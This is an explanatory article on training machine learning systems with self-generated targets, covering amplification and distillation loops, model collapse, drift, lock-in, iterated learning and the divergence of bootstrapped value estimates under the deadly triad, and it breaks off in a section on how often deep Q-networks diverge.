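# Training on self-generated, improving targets and the risk of feedback drift

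## How a system comes to train on targets it made itself

In machine learning, a training target is the output a system should have given, and training adjusts the system's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to bring its output closer to the target. The target usually comes from outside the system, such as a person's label for a photograph or a sales record of what a customer bought. A self-generated target comes from the system being trained, or from a recent copy of it. For example, a chess program can search possible continuations for a minute, then train its instant first guess to match the move the search found. A language model can answer one maths question 64 times, then train towards the answer it gave most often.

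Developers have used such methods to train game-playing programs for years, and now use them widely for language models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers on self-improving AI from 2024 onwards. Of these, 74% appeared in 2026, though the search favoured recent work.

### One generation of the loop

Let θ(k) stand for the system's parameters after k rounds of training. The methods then share one form:

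θ(k+1) = Distil(Amplify(θ(k)))

Amplification is any step that improves the system's output, such as search, voting, extra context or several copies working together. It takes extra time on every question and doesn't change the parameters. Distillation trains the system to produce the amplified output without that step. One round of amplification and distillation is a generation, and the next generation amplifies the system trained in the previous one.

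Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, wrote down nearly the same equation for reinforcement learning. Their object is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model's policy might, for example, give "Paris" a probability of 0.98 after "The capital of France is". An improvement operator maps the policy to a better one, and a projection operator finds the closest policy that the network can represent. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

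KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

which is zero when the network's probabilities q equal the target's probabilities p, and grows when q gives too little weight to outputs that p favours. If a search puts 0.9 on one move and 0.1 on another while the network splits evenly between them, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms).

A generation can lose its gain at either step. An excellent target does not help if the network cannot approximate it. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a modest improvement the network can copy may be more useful than a large one it cannot.

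The amplifying step can also lower accuracy. In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models re-solve a question with their previous attempt in view. They described this step by f, the chance that it fixes a wrong answer, and b, the chance that it breaks a right one. Accuracy rises only while f times the share of wrong answers exceeds b times the share of right ones. If f = 0.3 and b = 0.1, a model that is right 60% of the time gains 12 points and loses 6, while a model that is right 90% of the time gains 3 and loses 9. The same step therefore improves the weaker model and worsens the stronger one, and with enough repetitions both settle at an accuracy of f/(f+b), here 75%.

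That 75% is a fixed point, a state that the procedure leaves unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues require the best policy to be a fixed point of their loop, because otherwise further rounds would move the system away from it. But a bad policy can also be a fixed point. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, that answer wins the vote unanimously, and training on it leaves the model unchanged.

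### What enters from outside

Supervised learning from fixed labels has no such loop. The labels don't change when the system does, so a correct label still moves the system toward the right answer even when the system is badly wrong. The simplest form of reinforcement learning has no labels, but the environment returns a numerical reward, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. That reward doesn't depend on how the system rates its own play. When a system makes its own targets, this independence weakens or disappears, and the targets get better or worse as the system does.

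Training on self-generated targets is closer to reinforcement learning than this suggests. REINFORCE is a standard algorithm that makes rewarded behaviour more probable. Ghosh and colleagues show that its improved policy is the old policy with the probability of each course of action multiplied by the total reward it earned, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Here too, the system generates the candidates, and the measured reward provides the information about which are good. If the reward is replaced by a vote that gives 1 to the system's most popular answer and 0 to every other, the same formula moves all the probability onto the popular answer, whether or not it is correct.

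An outside signal is information in the loop that does not come from the system, such as a game result, a proof checker's verdict, real data, or a human judgment. Chen and colleagues rank signals by quality. Formal proof checkers come first because they accept no false proof, followed by tests and program execution, which are reliable but incomplete, and then learned judges. A model's confidence in its answers and the agreement among those answers come last, and neither is an outside signal. Across the literature, Chen and colleagues found stronger self-improvement where the signals were stronger, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

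Some targets combine outside information with the system's own estimates in a single number. A value estimate is a prediction of the total future reward from a state or action, for instance 0.6 for a chess position from which the program expects to win 60 games in 100. Bootstrapping means updating such an estimate towards a target that contains other estimates by the same system. If the program rates a position at 0.6 and, one move later, rates the new position at 0.7, it can raise the first estimate without waiting for the game to end. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the target as r + γV(s′), where r is the measured reward just received, V(s′) is the system's own estimate for the next state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

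Training depends on the situations a system learns from as well as on the targets. On-policy data comes from the policy, or way of acting, that is being trained, as when a Go program learns from games its current version has just played. Off-policy data comes from a different policy, as when the program learns from an archive of human games. Situations occur in different proportions in those games than they would in the program's own play.

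### Five loops

Five families of methods fill in the two steps quite differently.

| Loop | What amplifies | What the system copies | Outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning | Looking one step ahead before estimating | The reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state | The reward and the next state that actually occurred |
| Expert iteration | A search through possible moves, guided by the network | The share of the search spent on each move | The rules of the game and the results of finished games |
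| Majority-vote training | A vote among many sampled answers | The most frequent answer, through a reward for matching it | None about correctness; only the questions |
| Self-distillation | Extra information or context, or older or averaged parameters | The teacher copy's probabilities for each next word | Whatever the extra information brings in: much if it is a checked solution, none if it is the model's own attempt |
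| Iterated amplification | A person who splits a question among several copies of the system | The combined answer | The person's choice of subquestions and way of combining the answers |

The bootstrapped update described above is temporal-difference learning. Its exact counterpart, the Bellman backup, is the oldest form of the same loop. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, where they called the search the expert and the network the apprentice. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the method to language models. The majority-vote reward comes from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*. Iterated amplification comes from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, where they noted its similarity to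 expert iteration and the Bellman update.

Self-distillation is the hardest of the five to place. In the version that Wu and colleagues use, the teacher is a frozen copy of the initial model that is also given a reference solution. The student generates an answer without the reference, and training moves its probability for each next word towards the teacher's. If a person or a checker has verified the reference, the loop has a strong outside signal. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the model generated the references itself, which changes the kind of information used in training but leaves the code much the same.

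### Four ways for a loop to fail

Divergence means estimates or parameters grow without limit as training continues. Suppose each generation's targets are 10% above the current value estimates. An estimate of 1 grows to about 117 after 50 generations, even if the total reward in a real game never exceeds 1.

Drift is gradual movement away from the intended behaviour that nothing in the loop corrects. For example, a model that summarises company news might train on its own edited summaries, with each generation slightly more favourable to the companies than the last. The facts remain right and the prose remains varied, but the slant goes uncorrected because no part of the loop measures it.

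Collapse is a loss of variety or competence. A model that answers "0" to every maths question has collapsed, but it scores perfectly under a majority-vote reward because all of its samples agree.

Lock-in occurs when an early error becomes so dominant that further training does not undo it. Suppose the correct answer is 15, but a model answers 12 in 55% of its samples and 15 in the other 45%. A vote over many samples will usually choose 12, and training then makes 12 more common. Once 15 no longer appears among the samples, no later vote can choose it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains vote share round after round and shows that a check with an outside tool can correct it.

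These failures can occur separately, although people often call them all "collapse". If every value estimate inflates by the same 10%, the numbers diverge but the play does not change, because the same move is still rated best. Nothing in the answers of the model that always replies "0" grows without limit, since probabilities cannot exceed one. The news summariser drifts without losing any skill. A model can also stop drifting on one question, locked into the answer 12, while it answers a thousand others correctly and in varied ways.

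They can occur together. In some of the runs reported in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), a trait grew stronger from cycle to cycle and the text decayed into repeated fragments or strings of emoji. That combination is easy to detect, since a loop can measure how varied its outputs are. Chen and colleagues describe a case that is harder to detect, in which a loop is well grounded, varied and stable, and all its own measurements look healthy, but its aim is no longer the right one.

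### What an improving target offers

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, give two reasons not to keep a fixed teacher, despite these risks. Expert-written data is scarce and expensive, and human feedback may carry too little information once a model matches the people who provide it. The second problem is more fundamental because more money would not solve it. A student that only imitates is trained just to match its teacher.

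The Hex experiments of Anthony and colleagues show how a fixed teacher limits a network and how improving the teacher raises that limit. Hex is a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search, and it ended up about as strong as the search, winning 87 of 162 games. With a fixed teacher, improvement would more or less stop there. They then used a trained network to suggest promising moves to the search, and this guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games. The network made each search about half as fast, but this mattered little, since a plain search given twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against its former self. The guided search then served as a stronger teacher, and later networks comfortably beat the teachers from earlier in training. As *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) recounts, AlphaZero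 used the same kind of loop to reach superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, and no human teacher could have supplied targets at that level.

Language models show a similar effect without any game result to learn from. Zuo and colleagues trained a small model on competition maths problems using only its own majority votes as targets. After training, its single answers were more than 20 points more accurate than the initial model's majority vote over 16 samples. The accuracy of that initial vote would have been the limit if the targets had stayed fixed, but the votes improved as the model did.

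How far this can go is disputed, and the answer depends largely on what one counts as the ceiling. Wu and colleagues prove that n generations of their basic method make the model's first attempt as good as the initial model's attempt number n + 1, under the idealised assumption that distillation copies its targets exactly. With f = 0.3 and b = 0.1 again, a model that starts at 50% reaches about 72% after four generations. With more generations it approaches 75% but never passes it. The loop usefully moves the benefit of repeated refinement into the parameters, but the initial model determines the limit.

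*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) makes the general claim that a loop without outside information is a "closed amplifier" that can only rearrange ability the model already has, so every genuine gain has to come from outside. On this view, the maths result of Zuo and colleagues is less surprising than it looks, because beating the initial model's majority vote is much easier than beating everything it could produce in a great many attempts.

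An outside signal also has limits. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) trained a model on its own programs in a small text-editing language, where an exact interpreter checked every one. The level the model could reach rose from round to round, but in every run the untrained model overtook the trained one when both had enough attempts at each problem. Training could make rare successes more common once the interpreter confirmed them, but the model had to produce them first.

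## Copying one's own outputs without improving them

Without an amplification step, the loop reduces to θ(k+1) = Distil(θ(k)), so each generation trains on the previous one's outputs. This happens by accident when people post a language model's text on the web and developers collect it to train the next model. It can also happen when amplification stops improving the outputs. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 rounds of a method in which a model writes its own questions and learns from the answers it gives most often. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and later fell, and they describe the model in the late rounds as fitting samples it could already generate.

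### Perfect copies and finite samples

Suppose again that a model answers 12 in 55% of its samples and 15 in the other 45%, and that its successor trains on an unlimited number of them. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, write the expected loss of a successor R trained on outputs of its predecessor Q as

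E[−log R(x)] = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R),

where H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures how varied the predecessor's outputs are. The successor cannot change H(Q), and the KL term is zero only when R = Q. The best possible successor therefore gives each answer exactly as often as before. A perfect copy doesn't improve, but it doesn't get worse either.

In practice, each generation trains on a finite number of samples, n. The simplest learner counts how often each answer appears and adopts those frequencies. If an answer's current frequency is p, its frequency in the next generation, p′, has mean p and variance p(1−p)/n. Because the mean stays at p, the answer's frequency neither rises nor falls on average.

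Variety does have a direction. The quantity p(1−p) is 0.25 when an answer comes up half the time, and zero when it comes up always or never. Its expected value in the next generation is

E[p′(1−p′)] = E[p′] − E[p′²] = p − p² − p(1−p)/n = (1 − 1/n) p(1−p).

With n = 100, the expected variety falls by 1% per generation and halves in about 69 generations. With n = 10,000, it halves in about 6,900 generations. Zenil and colleagues derive the same factor for any number of possible answers.

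The process stops only when one answer has all the probability, since no other answer can then appear in a sample. Because an answer's expected frequency never changes, one that starts at 1% must take over completely in 1% of runs and disappear in the other 99%. The chance that it is already missing from the first sample of 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Being correct doesn't improve an answer's chances, so a right answer that starts at 45% takes over in only 45% of runs.

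If a thousand copies of the model went through the loop separately, each would eventually give only one answer. Different copies would settle on different answers, so the average answer frequencies across all the copies would stay close to where they started. Biologists call the same process genetic drift when chance removes gene variants from a small population, and *Words as alleles* connects models of genetic drift to language change.

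Larger samples slow the loss of variety, but they have to keep growing quickly to stop it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how much data each round needs. The answer is easy to work out for the counting learner. If the sample starts at 100 and doubles every generation, about 98% of the initial variety survives forever. If it grows by only 100 each generation, the variety still falls to zero, though extremely slowly.

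### Model collapse in language models

Model collapse is the degradation of models trained on their own outputs. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues distinguish an early stage, in which rare outputs disappear, from a late stage, in which the outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less. One cause is finite sampling. Neural networks introduce two more errors. The network may be unable to represent the data, just as a single bell curve cannot fit two peaks, and training may fail to find the best parameters even with unlimited data. Unlike sampling noise, these two errors can push the model in the same direction every generation.

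They also prove a result for bell curves, where each generation estimates a mean and a variance from a fixed number of samples. The variance shrinks to zero with probability one, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Both can happen because most runs stop changing after moving a modest distance, while a few move so far that they dominate the average.

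The language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. It measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model chooses between, so lower is better. Training on the real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. The trained model then read each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) in the training set and generated the next 64. These outputs became a training set of the same size for the next model, and so on for nine generations, with five runs in each setting.

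Without any of the original text, the models still learned much of the task, but their performance worsened, with perplexity rising from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the loss in performance was minor.

The samples drifted off topic as well as losing variety. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with more about churches. The fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. Discouraging repetition did not help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

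The models in this experiment wrote with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing each word at its actual probability. Beam search favours common phrases in every generation, much as a majority vote favours common answers. The experiment therefore did not test copying alone, and some of the damage probably came from this bias rather than from random drift.

### Replacing the real data or adding to it

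In most of the early experiments, each generation's data replaced the data before it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that data on the web accumulates instead. They trained language models of 9 to 126 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of very simple children's stories. Each model then generated a dataset of the same size, and a new model was trained from scratch on either the new stories alone or the original stories plus all those generated so far. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data was also synthetic, though it still counts as an outside signal.

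The results for the smallest model are below. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6 and 2.91 to about 18. At temperature 1.0 a model samples words according to its own probabilities, while at 0.3 it strongly favours the most likely ones.

| Training data for each new model | First model | Fourth model | Tenth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic set only, temperature 1.0 | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
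| Latest synthetic set only, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Latest synthetic set only, but larger each time | 1.82 | 2.18 | – |
| Everything so far, temperature 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | – |
| Everything so far, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | – |

Replacing the data made the models worse at both sampling temperatures, but much worse at 0.3, where the tenth model's perplexity was about 19,000. Favouring likely words therefore did much more damage here than copying without that bias. Accumulating data prevented the decline at both temperatures.

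The small improvement under accumulation could come from extra training steps rather than from the earlier models' outputs, since the dataset is four times as large by the fourth round. In a run on a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28 by the fourth model, but three passes over the real stories alone lowered it to 1.99.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, where each generation labels the same inputs using its fitted line plus fresh noise. Let c be the error of the first model, which trained only on real data. After n generations the expected error is:

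- c × n if each synthetic set replaces the last (a result they take from earlier work);
- c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) if the synthetic set also grows to match the accumulated data;
- c × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²) if all the data accumulates.

After 100 generations, these come to 100c, about 5.2c and about 1.63c. The last total never exceeds (π²/6)c, or about 1.64c, however long the loop runs. When the data accumulates, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the dataset on arrival, so its noise shifts the fitted line 1/i as far as it would if the batch were the whole dataset, and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

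Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated images of faces. The error still rose, although much more slowly than under replacement, and details such as glasses became rare. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention a conflicting experiment by another group, in which image quality fell quickly despite accumulation. In that experiment, each round seems to have added twice as much synthetic data as the dataset already held.

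### What remains in dispute

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as collapse. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a loop avoids collapse if its error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model has collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. The regression example avoids collapse under the first definition but not under the second. A hundred batches of real data would have cut the error to about c/100, while a hundred accumulated batches, 99 of them synthetic, leave it at 1.63c. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that accumulation gives a worse final model than training only on real data.

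The same distinction helps reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), collapse is unavoidable under pure replacement, but keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The first claim concerns whether errors accumulate over generations and the second whether more data keeps helping, so a loop can be stable and still get little benefit from most of the data it collects.

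A loop can need surprisingly little real data. Zenil and colleagues model a loop where a share α of each update comes from the real distribution and the rest from the current model, so each update multiplies the model's distance from the real distribution by 1 − α. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., the distance goes to zero even though the share does too. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., half the initial distance remains forever. The outcomes differ because the first series adds up to infinity and the second does not. With finite samples, the number of real examples per generation should also keep growing, so that the correction outweighs the sampling noise. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) finds a sharp criterion of this general kind for bell curves fitted to accumulating data.

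A steady supply of real data may still be too small. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, on 10% fresh real data and 90% synthetic data in each round. The models' outputs still spread further from the real distribution over time. In Zenil and colleagues' mixing model, a 10% share of real data removes only a tenth of the inherited error per generation, so the total error can reach ten times what a single generation adds.

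By late 2026, there is little dispute that repeatedly replacing training data with fixed-size samples of model output destroys information, or that retaining real data can prevent this. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result that accumulating data works only under certain regularity conditions. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that the proposed remedies assume a developer who controls the loop, knows which model generated the data, or has labels. A company that collects text from the web may meet none of these conditions.

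### Convergence to the learner's prior

The counting learner has no preferences, so where it ends up depends on chance. Most learners pick up some patterns more easily than others, and a long chain of copying can reveal these preferences. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analysed this for human languages. In iterated learning, each person learns a language from the utterances of someone who learned it in the same way.

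Their learners follow Bayes' rule. Each has a prior P(h), the probability it gives to language h before hearing anything. After hearing data d, it computes the posterior

P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / P(d),

where P(d|h) is the probability that a speaker of h would produce d. It then picks a language at random according to these posterior probabilities, and produces utterances for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish prove that the probability of each language converges to its prior probability, whatever language the chain started with.

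The main step of the proof shows that the prior is a fixed point. If one generation's languages follow the prior, the data they produce has probability P(d). The next learner then picks h with probability equal to the sum of P(h|d)P(d) over all possible data, which is P(h). The chain moves towards the prior because the first speaker's language influences the data only once, while the prior influences every learner.

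In one of their examples, two languages agree about half of all objects. Each learner hears one utterance, which is wrong 5% of the time, and gives the first language a prior probability of 60%. If the chain starts with a speaker of the second language, their formulas give the first language a probability of 36% after one learner, 50% after two and 59% after five. More informative data would slow this down, but the probability would still approach 60%.

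The result depends on all learners sharing the same prior and learning method, knowing exactly how speakers produce utterances, and learning only from the previous learner. It also depends on any language being able to change into any other eventually. This would fail if the two languages disagreed about every object and speakers never made mistakes, because each learner would copy its teacher perfectly and the first language spoken would last forever. It also fails for the counting learner, which can never recover an answer that has disappeared. If what learners hear also depends on the structure of the world, the final languages reflect the world as well as the prior.

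Learners who always pick the most probable language still favour languages with a high prior, but how strongly the prior favours them may no longer matter. In the two-language example, the first language ends up with a probability of about 95%, whether its prior was 51% or 94%. The noise level and the overlap between the languages determine that figure. When the prior exceeds 95%, it outweighs any single utterance, so learners always choose the first language.

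In *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, Kirby (2017) reports the same amplification in a model of regular and irregular word forms. Even a tiny preference for regularity produced highly regular languages, and the effect was larger when each learner saw less data. He also describes an experiment in which people copied an abstract drawing and passed their copy to the next person. The drawings became simpler down the chain when people drew from memory, but stayed about as complex when the original remained in view. Copying errors occurred in both conditions, so errors alone do not explain the simplification.

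Neural networks may be closer to the learners who pick the most probable hypothesis, since Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret gradient descent, the standard training method, as making that choice. A slight preference could then grow over generations, as some traits did in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. But the analogy is loose. Gerstgrasser and colleagues started each model from scratch, which roughly matches the assumption of a shared prior. When developers keep training the same model, each generation inherits the last one's parameters, so its preferences can change along with its outputs and the convergence proof no longer applies.

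## When value estimates learned from themselves diverge

Copying without improvement loses information slowly. Temporal-difference learning can fail much faster, even though every target includes a reward measured in the environment. Its value estimates can grow without limit when every reward is zero and the correct estimate for every state is therefore zero.

### Why a table of estimates converges

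After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward r, temporal-difference learning changes its estimate as follows:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the target and the current estimate. The step size α sets the fraction of this gap that each update closes. In the earlier chess example, where the ratings were 0.6 and then 0.7, with no discounting, a step size of 0.1 raises the first rating to 0.61.

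The Bellman backup does this for every state at once, closing the whole gap and averaging over all possible next states instead of using the one that occurred. When the system also chooses its actions, the backup uses the action with the highest resulting value.

Suppose two tables each store one value per state and differ by at most d in any entry. A backup adds the same rewards to both, so the rewards cancel when we subtract one new table from the other. This leaves γ times an average of the old differences. That average can't exceed d, so the new tables differ by at most γd. The bound also holds when the backup takes the best action, because the maximums of two lists can't differ by more than the largest difference between corresponding entries.

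The Bellman backup is a contraction, so each backup multiplies the distance between any two value tables by at most γ, a factor below 1. Repeating it leads from any starting table to a single fixed point, the table of true values. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 10 falls to about 0.05 or less after 50 backups, because the targets then contain 50 steps of real reward and the original guess has a weight of only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Each backup reduces the weight of the self-generated part of the target, much as a steady share of real data dilutes inherited errors in a copying loop.

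The guarantee extends to learning from single steps. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and its target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which uses the next action with the highest estimated value. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) explains that a table of these estimates converges to the correct values if the system tries every action in every state often enough and the step sizes gradually go to zero.

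### How shared parameters break the guarantee

Chess has far too many positions to list in a table, so a network with shared parameters computes the estimates. This approach, called function approximation, lets a program evaluate positions it has never encountered, but changing one estimate also changes others.

The smallest example of the danger has two states, A and B, and one parameter, w. The estimate is w for A and 2w for B. A always leads to B with reward 0, and no reward ever follows, so both true values are 0 and w = 0 is exactly right. If the system learns only from the step out of A, the temporal-difference error is

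0 + γ(2w) − w = (2γ − 1)w,

and the update is

w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w = [1 + α(2γ − 1)]w.

In the lecture course *Advanced Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, Hanna starts from w = 10 with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. Each update multiplies w by 1.098, so it rises to 10.98 and then 12.06, passing 1,000 by the 50th update and 100,000 by the 100th. The first update raises A's estimate by 0.98, but it also raises B's by 1.96, which moves the target up by 1.94 and widens the gap the update was supposed to reduce.

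The multiplier exceeds 1 whenever γ is above 0.5, however small the step size α. With α = 0.001, w doubles about every 700 updates instead of every 7. A negative w diverges toward negative infinity. The value w = 0 is a fixed point, but any small departure from it grows.

Now suppose that B ends the episode with reward 0, and that the system learns from that step as well. The target for B is 0, so the error is −2w. B's estimate also moves twice as fast as w does, which doubles the size of the update, and the contribution is −4αw. Applying both updates together gives

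w ← [1 + α(2γ − 1) − 4α]w = [1 + α(2γ − 5)]w.

With the same numbers, the multiplier is 0.698, so w falls from 10 to 6.98, then to 4.87, and is below 0.3 after ten rounds. With small steps, one update from B is enough to offset four from A. If the system learned from episodes as they unfold, every visit to A would lead to a visit to B, which is more than enough for the estimates to converge.

The correction from B can be much weaker. In a variant in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), B leads back to itself forever instead of ending the episode. With estimates of w for A and 2w for B, B's target is 0.99 of its own estimate, so an update from B changes w by only −0.04αw, while one from A changes it by +0.98αw. It would take about 25 updates from B to offset each one from A. Real experience would supply that many, since a system that reaches B stays there, but a dataset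 with equal numbers of transitions from A and B would have too few from B.

### Baird's counterexample

Baird's counterexample from 1995 shows that value estimates can diverge even with more than enough parameters, not only when two states share one. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, five outer states all lead to one inner state under the policy whose value the system is learning, while the training data contains all six states equally often.

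In the usual version of the example, all rewards are 0. Each outer state's estimate is twice its own weight plus a shared weight, and the inner state's estimate is its own weight plus twice the shared weight. These seven weights can exactly represent any values for the six states, including the correct value of 0 for every state.

The inner state's own weight starts at 10 and all the others start at 1, so the outer estimates are 3 and the inner estimate is 12. With γ = 0.99, every target is 11.88, so all five outer states push the shared weight up, while the inner state pushes it down only slightly. One round of updates, averaged over the six states with α = 0.1, raises the outer estimates to about 4.33 and the inner one to about 13.47. The outer states' error grows from 8.88 to 9.01, and with further rounds the weights grow without bound.

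The standard update treats the target as fixed, although the target depends on the same weights. As a remedy, Baird proposed residual gradient algorithms, which also account for how changing the weights moves the target. In the two-state example, this multiplies w by 1 − α(2γ − 1)², or about 0.904, so w shrinks. These algorithms are guaranteed to converge, but generally to a different solution from the one temporal-difference learning is meant to find.

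### What on-policy data guarantees

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) proved in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that temporal-difference learning converges with probability one when value estimates are linear, meaning they are weighted sums of fixed features of each state. This holds if the system learns from states as it visits them while following the policy it is evaluating, and if its step sizes shrink suitably.

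They also bound the final error. It is at most

(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)

times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve. Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the targets rely on longer runs of measured rewards instead of the estimate for the very next state. With γ = 0.99 the factor is 100 for λ = 0, about 11 for λ = 0.9, and 1 for λ = 1. This is only an upper bound, but it suggests that heavy bootstrapping can cost accuracy even when it converges.

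In their proof, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy treat each round as a Bellman backup followed by a fit, which finds the closest estimates the weights can represent. These are the same two steps as amplification and distillation. They measure distance by squared errors, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. By this measure, the backup is a contraction and the fit never increases distance, so the two steps together are also a contraction.

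With other weights, the fit can undo the improvement from the backup. In the version where B leads back to itself, a backup turns estimates of 10 and 20 into 19.8 for both states, so the largest error falls slightly, from 20 to 19.8. If the fit gives A and B equal weight, the closest pair in which B's estimate is twice A's is 11.88 and 23.76, which is worse than the estimates at the start of the round. If the fit counts only B, where the policy spends nearly all its time, the same targets give 9.9 and 19.8, and the estimates shrink round after round.

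Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also report a strong converse. For any sampling proportions that differ from the policy's own, there is some process and some set of linear features for which the estimates diverge. A mismatch doesn't always cause divergence, as the two-state example showed.

### The deadly triad

The examples all combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which reinforcement learning researchers call the deadly triad. Removing any one of them stops the divergence in the two-state example. The table uses w = 10, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, and B ends the episode.

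| Change to the example | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None: only A's updates count | Each update multiplies w by 1.098 | Divergence |
| A table instead of a shared parameter | A's estimate rises from 10 towards 19.8, while B's stays at 20 | Stable but wrong |
| The actual total reward as A's target, instead of an estimate | Each update multiplies w by 0.9 | Convergence to 0 |
| On-policy data, with updates from both states | Each round multiplies w by 0.698 | Convergence to 0 |

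The table of estimates is wrong because nothing corrects its entry for B. Achiam and colleagues note that, in general, a state missing from the data keeps its initial estimate, and bootstrapping passes any error in that estimate to the states that lead to it. When the estimates share a parameter, the error grows instead of staying bounded.

Developers are reluctant to give up any of the three. Large problems need function approximation. Bootstrapping makes learning faster and lets a system learn in tasks that never end. Off-policy learning lets it explore with one policy while learning about another, or reuse old data.

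Achiam and colleagues show how the ingredients combine in a single update. For small steps, the new estimates are approximately

Q′ = Q + αKD(TQ − Q).

TQ is the bootstrapped target, D records how often each state and action appears in the data, and K measures how much an update to one estimate changes each of the others. When the estimates are stored in a table, K has no entries linking different states, so updating one state's estimates doesn't change those of other states. The three multiply together, which helps explain why moderate amounts of each can be dangerous in combination.

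Achiam and colleagues also derive a condition that guarantees a contraction. With γ = 0.99 and evenly spread data, the total unwanted influence of all other estimates on any one estimate must be less than about 1/199 of that estimate's influence on itself. Hardly any useful network would satisfy this. Many networks train well anyway, so the condition is evidently much stricter than necessary. Achiam and colleagues use it mainly as a guide to what makes learning less stable.

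The triad is a rule of thumb. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states that any two of the ingredients are safe together, and cites TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon program that used a neural network and bootstrapping but learned from its own current play. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (Gordon, 2000) partly supports this by showing that for two algorithms, one of them used in TD-Gammon, the weights may oscillate but cannot diverge. But Tsitsiklis and Van Roy describe a nonlinear approximator whose estimates diverge under ordinary temporal-difference learning. They call it somewhat contrived and leave open whether a standard neural network could behave the same way. The firm guarantee for on-policy data therefore applies only to linear estimates.

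### How often deep Q-networks diverge

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network trained by Q-learning on stored past experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it has all three ingredients of the triad. It still learned to play many Atari video games well, which one would not expect from the counterexamples alone.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) tested how often such networks diverge by training 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each. The variants differed in network size, in the number of measured rewards in each target before it bootstraps (1, 3 or 10), and in how strongly training favoured experiences with large errors, which makes the data more off-policy. They also used four kinds of target, with or without a correction for overestimation and with or without a target network (a delayed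 copy of the network that supplies the estimates).

Each reward lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Any larger estimate counted as soft divergence. In more than 57,000 runs, no estimate grew too large for the computer to represent, but soft divergence occurred in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning targets.

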